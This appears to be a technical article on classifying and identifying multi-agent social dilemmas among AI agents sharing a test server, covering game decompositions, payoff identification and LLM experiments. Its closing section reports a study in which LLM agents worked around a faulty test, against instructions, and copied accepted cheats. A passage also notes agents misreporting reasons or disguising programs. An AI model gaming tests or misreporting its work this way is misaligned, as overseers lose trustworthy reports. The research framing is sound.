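The game has a harmonic part when the agents' interaction effects differ. An agent's interaction effect is l − g, or how much more attractive grabbing becomes to it when the other agent grabs. For example, the effects differ if A wants the server to itself while B prefers to run its tests when A does, because B can reuse files that A's tests leave behind.

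| Gain from grabbing | If the other holds back | If the other grabs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 3 |
| Potential part, either agent | 1 | 1 |
| Harmonic part, A | 2 | −2 |
| Harmonic part, B | −2 | 2 |

The interaction effects are −4 for A and 4 for B. Subtracting A's from B's and dividing by 4 gives 2, the size of the harmonic part, which is each agent's incentive to chase or escape the other. The rest is the potential part, a constant incentive of 1 run for each agent to grab. Measured by sums of squares, the harmonic part makes up 16/20, or 80%, of the incentives. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) uses the same decomposition to define a single measure that is zero for purely harmonic games.

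If these agents keep adjusting to each other, their choices will cycle. A penalty of 1 run for grabbing removes the game's potential component but leaves the cycle unchanged. Only a penalty above 3 runs would stop the cycle, though a fixed timetable may do so with less loss.

The decomposition has two weaknesses as a classification. Every symmetric two-choice game has a harmonic part of zero, because both agents have the same interaction effect, so the size of the harmonic part cannot distinguish a stag hunt from chicken. The decomposition also depends on the units used for each agent's payoffs. If an analyst records A's payoffs in chicken as test runs and B's as half-runs, B's interaction effect doubles from −2 to −4, and a harmonic part appears even though nothing has changed on the server.

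### Fear and greed

Researchers who train groups of agents tend to use a short list of inequalities. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a social dilemma as a game with R > P, R > S, R > (S + T)/2 (the optional condition from the first section), and greed (g > 0), fear (l > 0), or both. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), chicken has only greed, the stag hunt has only fear, and the prisoner's dilemma has both.

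This list does well at separating games by the remedy they need. The condition R > P excludes deadlock, and harmony is excluded because it has neither greed nor fear. An operator might want to treat the three remaining dilemmas differently from one another. To use the list, the analyst must measure R and P. The optional condition works best as a separate check, since a prisoner's dilemma that fails it still needs a remedy.

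In asymmetric games, it is safer to record fear and greed separately for each agent. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) requires each inequality to hold for both agents, and classifies a dilemma with greed but no fear as chicken. Applied literally, this rule labels a game chicken when A has chicken payoffs and B has prisoner's dilemma payoffs, even though grabbing is always B's best choice and the game has only one equilibrium.

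### More than two agents

A full table for ten agents with two choices each has 1,024 cells, each with ten payoffs. When payoffs depend only on how many of the others cooperate (hold back), a diagram devised by the economist Thomas Schelling can replace the table. Let C(x) be an agent's payoff from holding back when x of the others hold back, and D(x) its payoff from grabbing. A Schelling diagram plots both against x, which takes 20 numbers for ten agents. With two agents, D(1) − C(1) is g and D(0) − C(0) is l.

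Suppose each of ten agents gets C(x) = 0.5x if it holds back and D(x) = 0.5x + 1 if it grabs, where x is the number of other agents holding back. An agent always gets 1 more by grabbing, but each gets 4.5 if all hold back and only 1 if all grab, so this is a ten-player prisoner's dilemma. Four agents that agree to hold back get 1.5 each even if the other six grab, whereas three would get only 1 each, the same as if everyone grabbed. The minimum viable coalition is therefore four, which an operator could read as the number of users who would have to sign up to a voluntary limit. According to *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023), dilemmas with a larger minimum viable coalition generally take more coordination to solve.

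*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) draws such diagrams for two video games with five trained agents each. In Cleanup, agents must clean a shared water supply before apples will grow. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if agents pick too many. The researchers enforced each type of behaviour by changing the environment, for example by removing some agents' ability to clean.

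*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang et al., 2026) measured the curves for language-model agents in versions of both games with hidden rules. Five copies of GPT-6-Luna played together, with zero to five of them prompted to care about the group and the rest to care only about their own score. In the harvesting game, the selfish agents earned more at every x, so both fear and greed were present. The cleaning game had greed but not fear, because a lone cooperator earned more than an agent in an all-selfish group.

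This difference matters for the remedy because, in a separate test with five different models, one cooperative agent kept the cleaning game going at a cost to itself but could not save the harvest. However, the selfish prompt didn't forbid cleaning, so the curves compare dispositions rather than actions. An operator who wants to know what a quota would do needs curves for the actions.

The cleaning game resembles a volunteer's dilemma. Suppose a broken test blocks every agent on the server. An agent that repairs it loses 1 run, and every agent gains 4 runs if at least one repairs it. A volunteer therefore nets 3 runs whatever the others do. An agent that leaves the job to others gets 4 if somebody volunteers and 0 if nobody does. If no agent randomises, exactly one volunteers in equilibrium.

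Identical agents may have no way to decide which of them should repair the test. If they all randomise with the same probability, in equilibrium each declines with probability (1/4)^(1/(n − 1)), where n is the number of agents. The chance that nobody makes the repair is about 6% with two agents and about 21% with ten, so adding agents makes the repair less likely. A rota solves the problem, whereas a general appeal to cooperate may only lead all ten agents to repair the same test.

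The volunteer's dilemma also shows how the many-player inequalities can mislead. Hughes and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both define fear and greed by comparing defectors with cooperators when the total number of cooperators is the same. With one volunteer, the others get 4 and the volunteer gets 3, but a volunteer that stops gets 0, not 4. The correct comparison is between C(x) and D(x) with the number of other cooperators, x, held fixed, which is how Guo and colleagues read their diagrams. Anyone who compares agents that grabbed with agents that held back in the same hour of a log makes the same mistake as the inequalities.

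In a congestion game, agents choose among several resources, and the payoff from a resource depends on how many chose it. The nine agents in the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues were playing such a game when they all chose the server with room for six jobs and left the one with room for two idle. One agent would gain by moving to the idle server, and so would a second. A third would stay, because moving would lower its chance of success from 6/7 to 2/3 (if an overloaded server picks its jobs at random). The agents would then be split seven and two and finish eight jobs, the maximum.

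*A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) notes that congestion games are potential games, which is why moves like these eventually stop. The operator may only need to show the agents the current load and let them move one at a time. If all nine respond to the same reading at once, they could all move to the small server.

### Which scheme to use

| Scheme | Data needed | Keeps apart | Mixes together |
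|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff orderings | Each agent's ranking of all four outcomes | All the named two-choice games | Strong and weak versions of one game |
| 15 best-response classes | Signs of g and l | Games with a fixed best choice and games without | Stag hunt with chicken; prisoner's dilemma with deadlock and harmony |
| Signs of g and l, labels kept | Signs of g and l | Stag hunt, chicken and harmony | Prisoner's dilemma with deadlock |
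| Decomposition | Sizes of g and l in a common unit | Agents that settle and agents that chase each other | Stag hunt with chicken, if judged by the harmonic part |
| Social-dilemma inequalities | Signs of g and l, plus R against P and S | Prisoner's dilemma, chicken and stag hunt | Deadlock with harmony |
| Schelling diagram | Payoffs at many values of x | Many-agent dilemmas with and without fear | Agents with different roles |

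The signs of g and l for each agent are usually enough to predict what two agents will do, as long as the analyst keeps the labels. Where there are two equilibria, their sizes matter too. To choose a remedy, the analyst should also compare R with P, using the users' payoffs. This distinguishes the prisoner's dilemma from deadlock and takes one extra measurement instead of a full ranking.

A Schelling diagram works better for larger groups that share one resource, and a congestion model suits agents that choose among several resources. The decomposition is worth doing mainly when the logged agents keep switching back and forth without settling. The grid of 144 games is most useful at the end, for looking up which neighbouring games are still consistent with the estimates.

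## What observed choices can and cannot reveal

A log of choices can at best determine g and l. Even an unlimited number of choices would not determine R − P, which the operator needs to choose a remedy. In economists' terms, choices alone do not identify R − P.

### Why choices can't separate a dilemma from deadlock

Take any symmetric two-choice game. Add an amount k to both of A's payoffs when B holds back (T and R), and another amount m to both of A's payoffs when B grabs (P and S). The incentive numbers become

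(T + k) − (R + k) = T − R = g

(P + m) − (S + m) = P − S = l.

A's expected gain from grabbing, p × g + (1 − p) × l, is therefore unchanged, whatever A expects B to do. So A's best responses are also unchanged, and if B's payoffs change in the same way, the equilibria stay the same too. But R − P has changed by k − m, which can be any number.

In the prisoner's dilemma on the test server, subtracting 2.5 from T and R is enough to change the game's name:

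| | T | R | P | S | g | l | R − P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Deadlock | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |

This could happen on a real server if B's large batches leave behind compiled files that A can reuse. When B holds back, A has to compile the files itself and completes 2.5 fewer runs, whether or not it grabs.

Agents that choose their best response grab in every hour in both games. Agents that make mistakes also behave the same way in both games, as long as their mistakes depend only on the expected gain from grabbing. In one common model, the natural logarithm of the odds of grabbing equals that gain, and each agent grabs in about 77% of hours in either game. Yet a quota that makes both agents hold back would raise each agent's runs from 1 to 3 in the dilemma and lower them from 1 to 0.5 in the deadlock.

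The log doesn't show the externality, which is the effect of one agent's choice on the other's runs. When B switches to grabbing, A loses 3 or 4 runs in the dilemma but only 0.5 or 1.5 in the deadlock, depending on A's own choice. A can't avoid this loss by choosing differently, and B doesn't bear it, so if both care only about their own runs, neither has a reason to act on it.

Marris and colleagues prove the same result for any number of players and choices. The loss of information is large. If ten agents each have two choices, describing one agent's payoffs takes 1,024 numbers, and we can shift them in 512 independent ways, one for each combination of choices by the other nine, without affecting its incentives.

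### Which equilibrium is better

The same limit applies to coordination games. The stag hunt on the test server had T = 3, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 0. Subtracting 2 from T and R gives T = 1, R = 2, P = 3 and S = 0. Both versions have g = −1 and l = 3, the same two equilibria and the same 3/4 threshold for holding back. In the first version the agents do better if both hold back (4 against 3), and in the second they do better if both grab (3 against 2). An operator who saw both agents grabbing and persuaded them to hold back would help them in the first version and harm them in the second.

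Candogan and colleagues prove that for any game with an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, there is another game with the same incentives in which those equilibria are exactly the outcomes that nobody could improve on without making somebody else worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, adding 4.5 to P and S is enough. The payoffs become T = 5, R = 3, P = 5.5 and S = 4.5, so "both grab" is now the best outcome for both agents. An observer therefore can't conclude from the choices alone that the agents could do better, however wasteful a stable pattern of behaviour looks.

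This matters less to someone who only wants to predict behaviour. In *Learning the Structure and Parameters of Large-Population Graphical Games from Behavioral Data*, Honorio and Ortiz (2012) used voting records from the US Congress to infer which senators influence one another. They sought payoffs only "up to the degree needed to explain the joint behavior itself". Such a model may predict how other votes would change if one senator switched sides, but not whether the senators would be happier with the result.

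### Scale, untried choices and mixtures

Choices don't reveal the scale of the payoffs either. An agent that always picks its best response behaves the same with g = 2 and l = 1 as with g = 20 and l = 10. Mistakes don't reveal the scale by themselves, since an agent with large incentives and a lot of noise makes the same choices as one with small incentives and little noise. Scale doesn't affect which game the agents are playing or the stag hunt threshold, l/(l − g), but it can affect which remedy works. A penalty of 2.5 runs stops the grabbing if g is 2 and l is 1, but not if they are 20 and 10. One way to find the scale is to impose a known penalty for grabbing and raise it until the agent stops.

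A bigger problem is that agents often settle into one pattern. Suppose A holds back and B grabs in every hour of the log. If each agent's choice is a best response to the other's, A's l can't be positive and B's g can't be negative. But the log provides no evidence about A's g, because B never held back, or about B's l, because A never grabbed. The game might be chicken, but A could instead have the payoffs of harmony, B could have those of a prisoner's dilemma, or both.

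Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the problem in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They used a program that infers payoffs from behaviour, and had it assume that each player's payoff depends only on that player's own choice. They gave it one equilibrium of chicken, in which player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight. It inferred that player 1 gets 0.255 for swerving and −0.245 for going straight, and that player 2 prefers to go straight. These payoffs fit the observed behaviour perfectly. But if player 2 started to swerve, player 1 would go straight in the real game and keep swerving in the inferred one.

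Good behaviour can be just as uninformative. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if players in a stag hunt always cooperate, their choices put no limits on P or S. One payoff table they list as consistent with this behaviour has T = 0, R = 2, P = −1 and S = 0, which is harmony. An operator who mistook a stag hunt for harmony would see no need to reassure the agents about each other, but agents in a stag hunt may both switch to grabbing if they lose confidence in each other.

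Even when an agent sometimes grabs and sometimes holds back, its choices may reveal only a mixture of g and l. If A always expects B to hold back half the time, its expected gain from grabbing is (g + l)/2. That is 1.5 both in the prisoner's dilemma with g = 2 and l = 1 and in a chicken game with g = 4 and l = −1. To separate g from l, the analyst needs hours in which A thought B was more or less likely to hold back.

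Freihaut and Ramponi work through a stag hunt in which the separation succeeds. The two players choose with different, known amounts of noise. One picks stag 78% of the time and the other 89%, so each faces a different mixture of choices. The percentages and the noise levels give two equations for the expected gain from hunting hare:

0.89g + 0.11l = −2.58

0.78g + 0.22l = −2.14

The solution is g ≈ −3 and l ≈ 1. (The paper omits the minus sign.) If both players had the same noise level and chose alike, the two equations would be identical and could not determine g and l separately. The true payoffs in the example are T = 0, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. But T = 0, R = 3, P = 5 and S = 4 would produce the same percentages, and with those payoffs the players would be better off if both hunted hare.

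### Noise that can fit any data

The analysis so far assumes either that agents make no mistakes or that we know something about the mistakes they make. A popular way to model mistakes is quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995. It adds a random amount, averaging zero, to the payoff from each choice. Each player picks the choice with the highest total and correctly anticipates how often the others make each choice. The random amounts can stand for errors or for reasons that the analyst doesn't see.

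*On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that quantal response equilibrium can reproduce any pattern of choice frequencies in any game, as long as each choice has some chance of occurring and the analyst is free to pick the distribution of the noise.

Suppose the agents are in the prisoner's dilemma with g = 2 and l = 1, yet each holds back in 90% of hours. A's expected gain from grabbing is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 runs. Suppose also that A's payoff from holding back includes noise that averages zero: +2 runs with probability 0.9 and −18 runs with probability 0.1. When the noise is +2, holding back is better by 0.1 runs, so A holds back in 90% of hours. With the same noise in B's payoff, this behavior is an equilibrium.

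A Harmony game also fits the same log. With g and l both −2, the expected gain from grabbing is −2. If the payoff from grabbing also includes noise of +3 with probability 0.1 and −1/3 with probability 0.9, each agent grabs in 10% of hours. So with no limits on the noise, the analyst can't infer even the signs of g and l from the log.

Noise like this could arise if A's user had a mild reason to save money in most hours and an urgent deadline in one hour out of ten. Haile and colleagues show that the result still holds when the noise must have the same distribution for both choices, as long as the two amounts can be correlated. They see this as a problem for testing the model, not an objection to the model itself. But it means that a good fit in a single game, however long the log, is no evidence for the inferred payoffs unless the analyst had grounds for restricting the noise.

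### What restores the missing information

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, replied to an earlier draft of this result by restricting behaviour directly. Among other things, they require that a player make the better choice more often than the worse one. If agents hold back 90% of the time, grabbing must then pay less on average than holding back, which rules out the prisoner's dilemma. The requirement is reasonable for many agents, but a language model that tends to pick whichever option sounds more polite could violate it.

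Haile and colleagues see more promise in comparing games whose payoffs differ while the noise stays the same. Suppose the operator charges for grabbing, and A's expected gain from grabbing falls even after allowing for any change in B's behaviour. If A then grabs more often, the model is wrong. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2019) presents a statistical test of the model that doesn't assume a particular distribution for the noise. But the noise may not stay the same across games. Several laboratory studies that Haile and colleagues review suggest that the noise in people's choices changes with the stakes and with experience.

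Events that affect only one agent are also useful. *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information* (Bajari, Hong and Ryan, 2010) shows that such events can identify a game under weak assumptions about the form of the payoffs. For example, a deadline for B's user makes B more likely to grab without changing what A gets from either choice. If A knows about the deadline, its choices while B is under the deadline depend more on l, and its choices at other times depend more on g. The deadline must not affect A in some other way, such as by giving both users more work.

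Fu and colleagues suggest observing the same agent with different partners, or restricting the form that payoffs can take. They tested the second idea in simulated auctions, using two programs. The first could fit almost any payoff function, while the second had to explain a bidder's behaviour with a single number, the value the bidder placed on the item. Against the original bidders, strategies based on the first program's results earned 0.223 and those based on the second's earned 0.252, compared with 0.257 for a bidder with the true payoffs. Against new bidders who valued the item less, the corresponding figures were 0.366, 0.458 and 0.464. The restriction helped because the bidders' payoffs did have the assumed form, but an analyst studying agents on a test server may not know whether theirs do.

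None of these methods reveals whether R exceeds P, because they all rely on g and l. Outcome data can reveal it if completed runs are the payoff that matters and the log includes hours when both agents held back and comparable hours when both grabbed. Comparable hours may be hard to find. For example, if the agents had no tests to run in three quarters of the hours when both seemed to hold back, the average for R would be 0.75 instead of 3. With P at 1, the prisoner's dilemma would look like deadlock. Rerunning the system with the agents' behaviour chosen in advance avoids this problem.

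The operator could also turn the comparison into a choice by offering the agents a joint limit on grabbing that takes effect only if both accept. If both would otherwise grab, accepting changes an agent's payoff only when the other also accepts, in which case it gets R instead of P. A self-interested agent should accept in the prisoner's dilemma, where it would get 3 runs instead of 1, and refuse in the deadlock, where it would get 0.5 instead of 1. Offering the users the same limit would reveal their preferences instead of the agents'.

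A considerate agent can act just like a selfish agent with different incentives. For example, an agent in the prisoner's dilemma that counts the other's runs at a fifth of its own acts like a selfish agent with g = 1.4 and l = 0.2. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) work on inferring an agent's altruism separately from its own rewards in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*. An operator who can set the agents' level of consideration could use it to test whether they are in the dilemma or the deadlock. If both agents count the other's runs at half their own, the dilemma turns into chicken, but the deadlock has g = 1.75 and l = 0.25, so both agents keep grabbing. The test works only if the agents know each other's payoffs and follow the instruction on how much to count them.

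### Reading or asking for the agents' reasons

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and this can help the analyst find the missing payoffs. If A writes that B usually grabs at this hour, that is evidence about p, which the analyst needs to separate g from l. If A mentions a deadline, that may explain a choice that would otherwise count as noise.

An agent's stated reasoning is much weaker evidence about how it ranks R (both hold back) against P (both grab). The agent doesn't need to compare these outcomes to make its choice, so its reasoning may never mention the comparison. If the analyst asks, the agent may work out an answer on the spot that had no part in its decision. Its behaviour can't confirm the answer either. An agent that reports the dilemma's payoffs should make the same choices as one that reports the deadlock's payoffs, so a long record of doing what it said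 it would do is no reason to trust an agent's report of this ranking.

An agent's stated reasons can also be wrong in more ordinary ways. Its written reasoning may omit something that influenced its choice. It may choose what to tell others strategically, as when one of Anthropic's rival copies planned to disguise its program. Even an honest agent may misjudge its user, as Anthropic's book-trading agents often did.

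An operator is safer treating an agent's stated reason as a prediction. If agent A writes that both agents would finish more tests by holding back, the operator can limit both for a few hours and count the test runs they finish.

### Which data identify which quantity

The entries for g and l assume that the analyst has some justified restriction on the noise.

| Quantity | Data that identify it | What depends on it |
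|---|---|---|
| Sign of g | Choices when the agent expects the other to hold back | Prisoner's dilemma or chicken, against stag hunt or harmony |
| Sign of l | Choices when the agent expects the other to grab | Prisoner's dilemma against chicken; stag hunt against harmony |
| Ratio of g to l | Choice frequencies under at least two different expectations of the other agent | How much confidence a stag hunt requires; whether grabbing is risk-dominant |
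| Sizes of g and l | The same frequencies, plus a known fee or a known amount of noise | No label, but the size of an effective penalty |
| R against P | Outcomes in comparable hours, or a choice about a joint limit | Prisoner's dilemma against deadlock; the better equilibrium in a coordination game |
| 2R against T + S | Outcomes when both hold back and when only one does | Whether taking turns beats holding back |
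| Externalities, R − S and T − P | Outcomes for one agent as the other's choice changes | No label alone, but how much harm grabbing does |
| Payoffs to outsiders | Records of what happened to them | Useful cooperation against collusion |

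## Testing whether the agents respond to each other

The incentive numbers g and l predict an agent's choices only if the agent takes its payoffs into account. Suppose A and B hold back in every hour because their prompts call the test server "shared", and would do so whatever the payoffs. An analyst who assumes best responses would infer that g is negative, even if the real payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma. The operator might then expect the agents to keep holding back as long as the payoffs stay the same, but deleting the word "shared" from the prompts could make them stop. Methods that estimate payoffs from choices would still return values of g and l for these agents, but the values would be meaningless, so this test comes before the other statistical ones.

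Responding to payoffs and responding to the other agent need separate tests, because an agent that understands a prisoner's dilemma defects no matter what the other agent does.

| | A's choice depends on B's | A's choice doesn't depend on B's |
|---|---|---|
| A responds to payoffs | Stag hunt, chicken | Prisoner's dilemma, deadlock, harmony |
| A ignores payoffs | Imitation, or a fixed rule about others | Habit, which no game label predicts |

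The table applies only if A has some idea of what B is doing. In a stag hunt, A can't respond to B's choice if it learns nothing about B.

### Why acting alike proves little

Suppose a company has 100 test servers with two agents on each. Averaged over all 200 agents, the share of hours spent grabbing is one half. When one agent on a server grabs, the other is grabbing 82% of the time. When one holds back, the other is grabbing only 18% of the time. This looks like a stag hunt, in which agents do best by matching, but at least three explanations fit the figures exactly:

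- Shared model: on half of the servers, both agents are copies of a model that grabs in 90% of hours. On the rest, both are copies of a model that grabs in 10% of hours. No agent can see any other.
- Shared event: all the agents run one model, which grabs in 90% of hours when a software release is due and 10% otherwise. Releases are due in half of the hours. Again, no agent can see any other.
- Real influence: one agent on each server grabs at random in half of the hours, and the other sees this and does the same 82% of the time.

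Splitting the log by model and by release date would reveal the first two. For example, when a release is due, A grabs 90% of the time whatever B does. But the analyst can split the log only by things it records, and an unrecorded network fault affecting both agents could produce the same pattern.

Copies of a model can match very closely without any agreement. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players had ten rounds to put 120 units into a shared pool. When all six were copies of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 99.7% of the players contributed exactly 2 units in every round. They could see one another's earlier contributions, but they already matched in the first round, when there were none to see. Each copy could get 2 by dividing 120 units equally among six players over ten rounds.

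Economists call the difficulty of separating these explanations the reflection problem. The name comes from Manski (1993), *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, which examines when an observer can tell whether a group's average behaviour influences its members. Manski (2006), *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compares the problem to watching a person and their mirror image move together. An observer without some knowledge of optics could not tell, however long they watched, whether the image causes the person's movements, reflects them, or responds with the person to something else.

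A simple version of the model shows why more data doesn't help. Let an agent's tendency to grab be

y = β × (average y on its server) + γ × w,

where w is the workload, which is the same for every agent on a server, and β measures how strongly agents influence one another. Averaging over the agents on a server and solving gives

average y = γ × w / (1 − β).

If the logs show an average of 0.6w, then β = 0 with γ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 with γ = 0.3 both fit perfectly. But if the operator uses a new prompt that lowers each agent's own tendency to grab by 10 percentage points, the average falls by 10 points in the first case and by 20 in the second, where agents also respond to one another's restraint.

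An earlier version of the article, Manski (1991), shows that the problem can be solved if workloads differ both within and between servers. An agent's response to its own workload then gives γ, and its response to the average workload gives βγ/(1 − β). This works only if no unrecorded cause affects the whole group and the analyst knows which agents could influence which. An analyst who doesn't know the groups can't show from behaviour alone that the agents influence each other at all. This is a practical concern with AI agents, because two agents on different servers may still read the same code repository.

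Logs can at least provide a first check. Wang and Ortiz (2024), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Detect Strategic Behavior from Large-Population Observational Data*, predicted which mode people would choose in an online video game. In one typical comparison, adding data on whom each person had played with before raised average accuracy from 70.8% to 74.6%. On the test server, an investigator can similarly check whether B's past choices improve predictions of A's choices in hours held back from the analysis. If they don't, B may have little influence on A. Even an improvement could come from an event that affected both agents, and Wang and Ortiz acknowledge that their method may not separate strategic behaviour from correlation.

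### Three experiments on the agents

An operator who can experiment on the agents should start by changing A's payoffs while keeping the wording fixed. The most informative change reverses one of A's best responses. For example, cutting T from 5 runs to 2 changes g from 2 to −1, so A should now hold back if it expects B to hold back. Multiplying every payoff by ten is a weaker test, because it wouldn't change what a perfect best responder does. It also helps to include a case in which one choice is worse for A whatever B does and whatever A's attitude to risk. If A still makes that choice, its beliefs about B can't be the reason.

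The next step is to change the wording while keeping the payoffs fixed. The operator can rename the two choices, list them in a different order, translate the prompt, or stop calling the server "shared". If this changes A's choices as much as changing the payoffs did, any g and l inferred from the log may reflect the prompt more than the server. The new wording shouldn't change A's goal, as "Maximise your own runs" would, because that also changes the payoffs.

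In the third experiment, one coin toss each hour decides whether B grabs or holds back, and another decides whether A sees B's choice before making its own. When A can't see B's choice, A should grab about equally often whichever choice B made, and a difference suggests that information about B's choice is leaking to A. When A can see it, a difference is evidence that B's choice influences A, because neither a shared model nor a shared event affects the coin. Suppose A grabs in 60 of 100 hours after seeing B grab, and in 40 of 100 after seeing B hold back. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 34. This calculation treats the hours as independent, so A should start each hour with no memory of the others.

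The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Change A's payoffs | Change A's wording | Randomise what A sees of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model with a fixed habit | Little change | A may change | No change |
| Shared event | A may change, but the event still moves both agents | The event still moves both agents | No change |
| Influence through payoffs | A responds to B differently | Little change | A changes |
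| Imitation | A responds to B as before | A may change | A changes |

Whether A grabs more or less after seeing B grab is also informative, and the next section explains how to interpret it.

### What language models respond to

According to Huynh, Pham and colleagues, Lorè and Heydari found in 2024 that models differed in how strongly framing affected their choices compared with the structure of the game.

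Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, multiplied all the payoffs in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10, and called the choices "Option A" and "Option B". GPT-4o defected more as the stakes shrank, Mistral Large defected more as they grew, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no clear pattern. These results are hard to use because the scaling never changed the sign of g or l, and the paper reports the directions of the effects without exact rates. The paper also presents the payoffs as rewards but scores them as penalties. In Vietnamese at the smallest scale, Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have misread the payoffs and tried to maximise its penalties.

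A second experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that payoffs matter. Three agents each kept 10 units or put them into a pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.1, 2 or 2.9 and shared equally. An agent that contributed lost about 6.3, 3.3 or 0.3 units, after counting its share of the return. All three models generally contributed more as this loss shrank. Contributions also often dropped faster in Vietnamese than in English.

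Instructions can move behaviour much further. In *Using Large Language Models to Categorize Strategic Situations and Decipher Motivations*, Xie, Mei and colleagues (2025) kept the rules of five economic games fixed and varied only the system prompt (a model's standing instructions). The model's choices covered a narrow range when the prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", but rewritten prompts produced the full range found among 68,779 human players. Many of the prompts described a motive, such as self-interest or generosity, so the experiment mostly shows how easily an operator can change an agent's goal, not that agents ignore payoffs once they have one.

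*Cooperation Without Adaptation* separates these effects better, with 3,950 games and five models of a kind companies might deploy in large numbers. Each player started with 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 per round. If the pool missed its target of 120, everyone lost their remaining units with probability p. At p = 0.1, players keep an average of 36 units each if nobody contributes and 20 if the group meets the target exactly. At p = 0.9, the averages are 4 and 20. A group that cares only about its average payoff should therefore contribute nothing when p is below 1/2 and exactly 120 when p is above 1/2.

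Four of the five models contributed about 20 units per player at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed at zero risk, where contributing helped nobody. Replacing loaded terms such as "climate account" with neutral ones made little difference, but stating that only the player's own payoff mattered had a large effect at zero risk:

| Average contribution per player | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
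|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low contribution at 10% risk to the full share at 90%. An agent that strongly dislikes risk might reasonably contribute 20 units at 10% risk, but risk aversion can't explain contributing at zero risk. In separate questions, three of the models usually identified which strategy earned more at each level of risk, yet they contributed much the same at every level, so they didn't simply misunderstand the game.

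The researchers also placed each model with five scripted partners. For four of the models, the partners' behaviour explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions, while risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5%. Risk would have explained half of the variation for a perfect best responder. These agents therefore respond to their partners but hardly respond to risk, one of the main things that determines their payoffs. An analyst who saw only that they react to their partners could easily overestimate how well a payoff table would predict their behaviour.

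*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) found that a language model can have information about its opponent's strategy and still make poor use of it. Three open models played two-choice games with random payoffs against an opponent that chose each action with a fixed probability. The researchers trained a simple statistical model to estimate the opponent's strategy from each language model's internal activity. Choosing the best response to that estimate would have raised the payoff in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B's own choices closed only 34% of the gap between random play and the best possible play.

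Part of the problem was a bias towards the letter A. When the better action was labelled A, the models often chose it with a probability above 90%, but when it was labelled B, the probability was much lower. An analyst who labels grabbing "A" in a test prompt could mistake this bias for a positive g, so it makes sense to swap the labels in half of the trials. With the newer GPT-5.4 mini, the gap mostly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

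### Randomised evidence of influence

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested directly whether one agent's conduct changes another's. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models, and registered each experiment's design and predictions in advance. Every agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade agents from working around the tests and told them to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it worked around the faulty test to pass it.

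When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 33% cheated in the first round. They could not have been copying earlier submissions, because the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Single agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68. Like a shared event, the sentence pushed all the agents toward cheating.

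In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated themselves, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. Chance didn't decide which agents saw a cheat, so some of this gap could have other causes, such as a problem that tempted the whole team. Other experiments avoid this difficulty because Vaid wrote the record and chose how many accepted cheats it contained:

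| Share of agents that cheated | No accepted cheats shown | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The record influenced these models. Claude Opus 5.5 did not follow it and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. These two figures have the same weakness as the 94% and 4%, because only the first cheater was planted. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail was enough to raise cheating from 0% to 14%. The problem also mattered, since all 3,055 agents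 followed the rule on the second one.

### Imitation or a payoff interaction

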